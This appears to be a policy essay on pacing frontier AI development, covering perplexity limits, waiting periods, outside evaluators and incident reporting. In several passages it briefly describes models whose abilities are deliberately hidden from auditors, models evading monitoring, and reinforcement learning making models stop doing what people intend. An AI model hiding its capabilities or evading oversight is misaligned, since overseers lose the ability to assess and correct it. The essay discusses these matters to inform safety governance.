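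Statements deserve more weight when making them could hurt the speaker. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining figures on 22 November, although he thought they would give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published its curve in what he described as a response in kind. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI companies rarely share such data.

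### Three ways for policy to fail

Governments have to act on this sort of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is about controlling technology. He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet see why they should. By the time its harms are clear, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He mentions that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

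Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant use the term "pacing problem" to mean that technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can adapt. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the treelike giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

Each problem can occur without the others. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but it might still not know whether a new model was dangerous. A two-year legislative process could be too slow even if everyone knew what the danger was and how to prevent it. Leaded petrol changed so little over the decades that lawmakers had plenty of time to respond, but engines and refineries had come to depend on it.

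The remedies differ too. Better evidence eases the evidence dilemma. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse. In AI, that is a reason to be careful about releasing models for anyone to download, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but nobody can recall millions of downloaded copies. Solving the pacing problem requires faster institutions or slower technology, and in the autumn of 2026 the heads of AI companies began to seriously discuss slowing the technology.

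### A limit based on pretraining loss

Amodei calls this "pacing the frontier". Leicht distinguishes three ways to do it. Governments or companies can limit inputs, such as the computing power used for AI research. They can set safety gates, which a developer must pass before going further. Or they can set speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. He thinks a lasting policy would combine all three.

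In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

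Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity, on OpenAI's measure, falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7. He writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that people may not be testing for them. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. This ignorance is a reason to set a limit on a general measure, because a list of forbidden abilities can't include one nobody has thought of. But it also makes any particular limit hard to justify, since nobody can say what would happen just beyond it.

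Comparing models from different companies is a smaller difficulty. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100. If one splits the passage into 50 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 2.0 and 1.25. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are not hard.

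Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears. Auditors would notice that, but a company could raise the loss more subtly. If a model gave every correct token nine-tenths of its usual probability, its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, while its best guess at the next word would usually stay the same. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

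### What the limit leaves out

Kaplan agrees that companies could raise the loss without weakening the model, but his reply is mainly about reinforcement learning. The loss doesn't capture this later training, which uses rewards. A news report in Chinese, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures, in which GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's capability scale, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

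Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will stop doing what people intend. Anthropic does this training in thousands of environments, where models attempt tasks and get feedback, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could slow the growth of capabilities and still make each new model more dangerous.

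Readers might discount Anthropic's objections to a rule that its competitor OpenAI proposed, but Larsen and colleagues, who don't sell models, share much of the concern. They find it plausible that later training alone could turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter AI despite the limit. Pachocki himself listed advances outside pretraining as a challenge.

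Larsen and colleagues worry more about research that continues while companies observe the limit. Suppose AI would normally gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, half of them from better methods. If a limit holds for a year while companies keep improving their methods without using them, they could gain 7 points almost at once when it ends. Someone could also steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and race ahead.

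They still favour the proposal. A sudden catch-up would make it harmful only if the faster progress later outweighed the time gained, and companies could lift the limit gradually. The proposal omits later training, which is a reason to add further limits, and companies could amend a standard once they had one. This view fits Kaplan's suggestion that developers track, alongside loss, a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

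The milestone is probably the weakest part of the plan. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. Companies under commercial pressure could declare that they had met a vague milestone, while a precise one might be out of reach, in which case the temporary limit would last indefinitely. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or make companies wait before using new models.

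### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei (2026) proposes such a wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for frontier developers. The law would have five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially.

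Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

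The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model every 100 days. Its researchers would have the newest model's help for 86 of those days with a 14-day wait, but for only 10 with a 90-day wait, so they would do nearly all their work with the previous generation. The longer wait also leaves more time for study. METR had ten working days to test Claude Mythos 5.1, which is almost exactly Anthropic's 14 days. The 77-day study cited earlier would fit only into the longest initial wait Amodei suggests.

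Häggström calculates that the 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, assuming AI needs six more generations before people can no longer stop it and doesn't improve at all during the waits. On the same assumptions, the legal version would add 360 to 540 days. Both figures are too high, because people and older models would go on improving AI in the meantime.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei emphasises competition, calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Häggström replies that someone on course to destroy the world should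 delay doing so whatever competitors do.

They disagree about how competitors would respond. If competitors would carry on, a company that stops may mainly change who builds the dangerous system and give the world a few more months. But companies do sometimes copy each other's precautions. Amodei tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its practices to let the companies they turned down know why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is weak evidence, because he is describing his own company's success. A law would make competitors' responses matter less by binding all American companies equally, though it would not bind companies in China.

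Shortly before either proposal appeared, Leicht's main complaint about pacing was that "no one knows what that means". Because the idea was so vague, opponents could attack plans nobody had made and supporters could promise benefits no actual rule would deliver. A 14-day wait is more definite, but its scope is still open to argument. Developers would have to decide when a model has "significantly greater capabilities", and whether an engineer who asks the model to fix a fault in data-filtering software is improving future models. Amodei himself describes the use of AI in AI research as a broad spectrum.

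Leicht wants people to settle such details now because he expects governments to slow AI sooner or later. He thinks that without a workable plan they will do it crudely, for example by shutting down a laboratory or banning new models.

### Learning faster

Faster studies, like slower development, can keep evidence current. How far old evidence understates a capability depends on its age divided by the doubling time, so halving the time studies take helps analysts as much as doubling the doubling time. Faster studies also cost developers much less and need no agreement between competitors. But some effects of AI take time to appear, which limits how much analysts can shorten *L*, and knowing about a danger sooner helps only if somebody can act on it.

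Outside access shortens the delay most directly. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would report incidents and examine the company's training methods as well as its finished models. Unlike a bank, Anthropic is admitting them by choice. According to Parekh's summary, the law Amodei outlined in November would let government or licensed testers block both releases and internal training, so a company could no longer end an inconvenient investigation.

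Incident reports reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic might have missed its own three cases if OpenAI had not disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei wants the law to require disclosure of serious incidents, and notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. But people may hide mistakes if they expect punishment. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules. Pilots who report unintentional violations can often avoid a penalty.

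Reviews help people who can't read every study, as long as the reviews stay up to date. If a yearly review is fully current when it appears, its readers are on average using evidence six months old. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best task time horizon grows 3.2-fold in that time. With quarterly editions, the average age falls to a month and a half and the growth to 1.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report* moved toward more frequent publication in 2025, with two shorter updates in October and November between its yearly editions. More frequent reviews leave less time for checking, so they suit measurements better than disputed explanations.

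Agreeing on thresholds in advance saves time once people have the evidence and must decide what to do. A legislature can debate once which test result should trigger which precaution, and the precaution then applies without a new bill. To be useful, the threshold has to be well below the level that people fear. Suppose they expect serious danger from models with a task time horizon of 160 hours, and a defence takes six months to prepare. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, preparation must start at about 50 hours. If the test takes another 77 days, the threshold has to be about 31 hours, only slightly above the 27 hours of November's best public model.

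The result also has to be hard to dispute. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research shows the difficulty. METR thought the July models might already have crossed it. By November, according to Constantin, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If a threshold depends on such an uncertain estimate, whoever makes the estimate effectively decides when the precautions begin.
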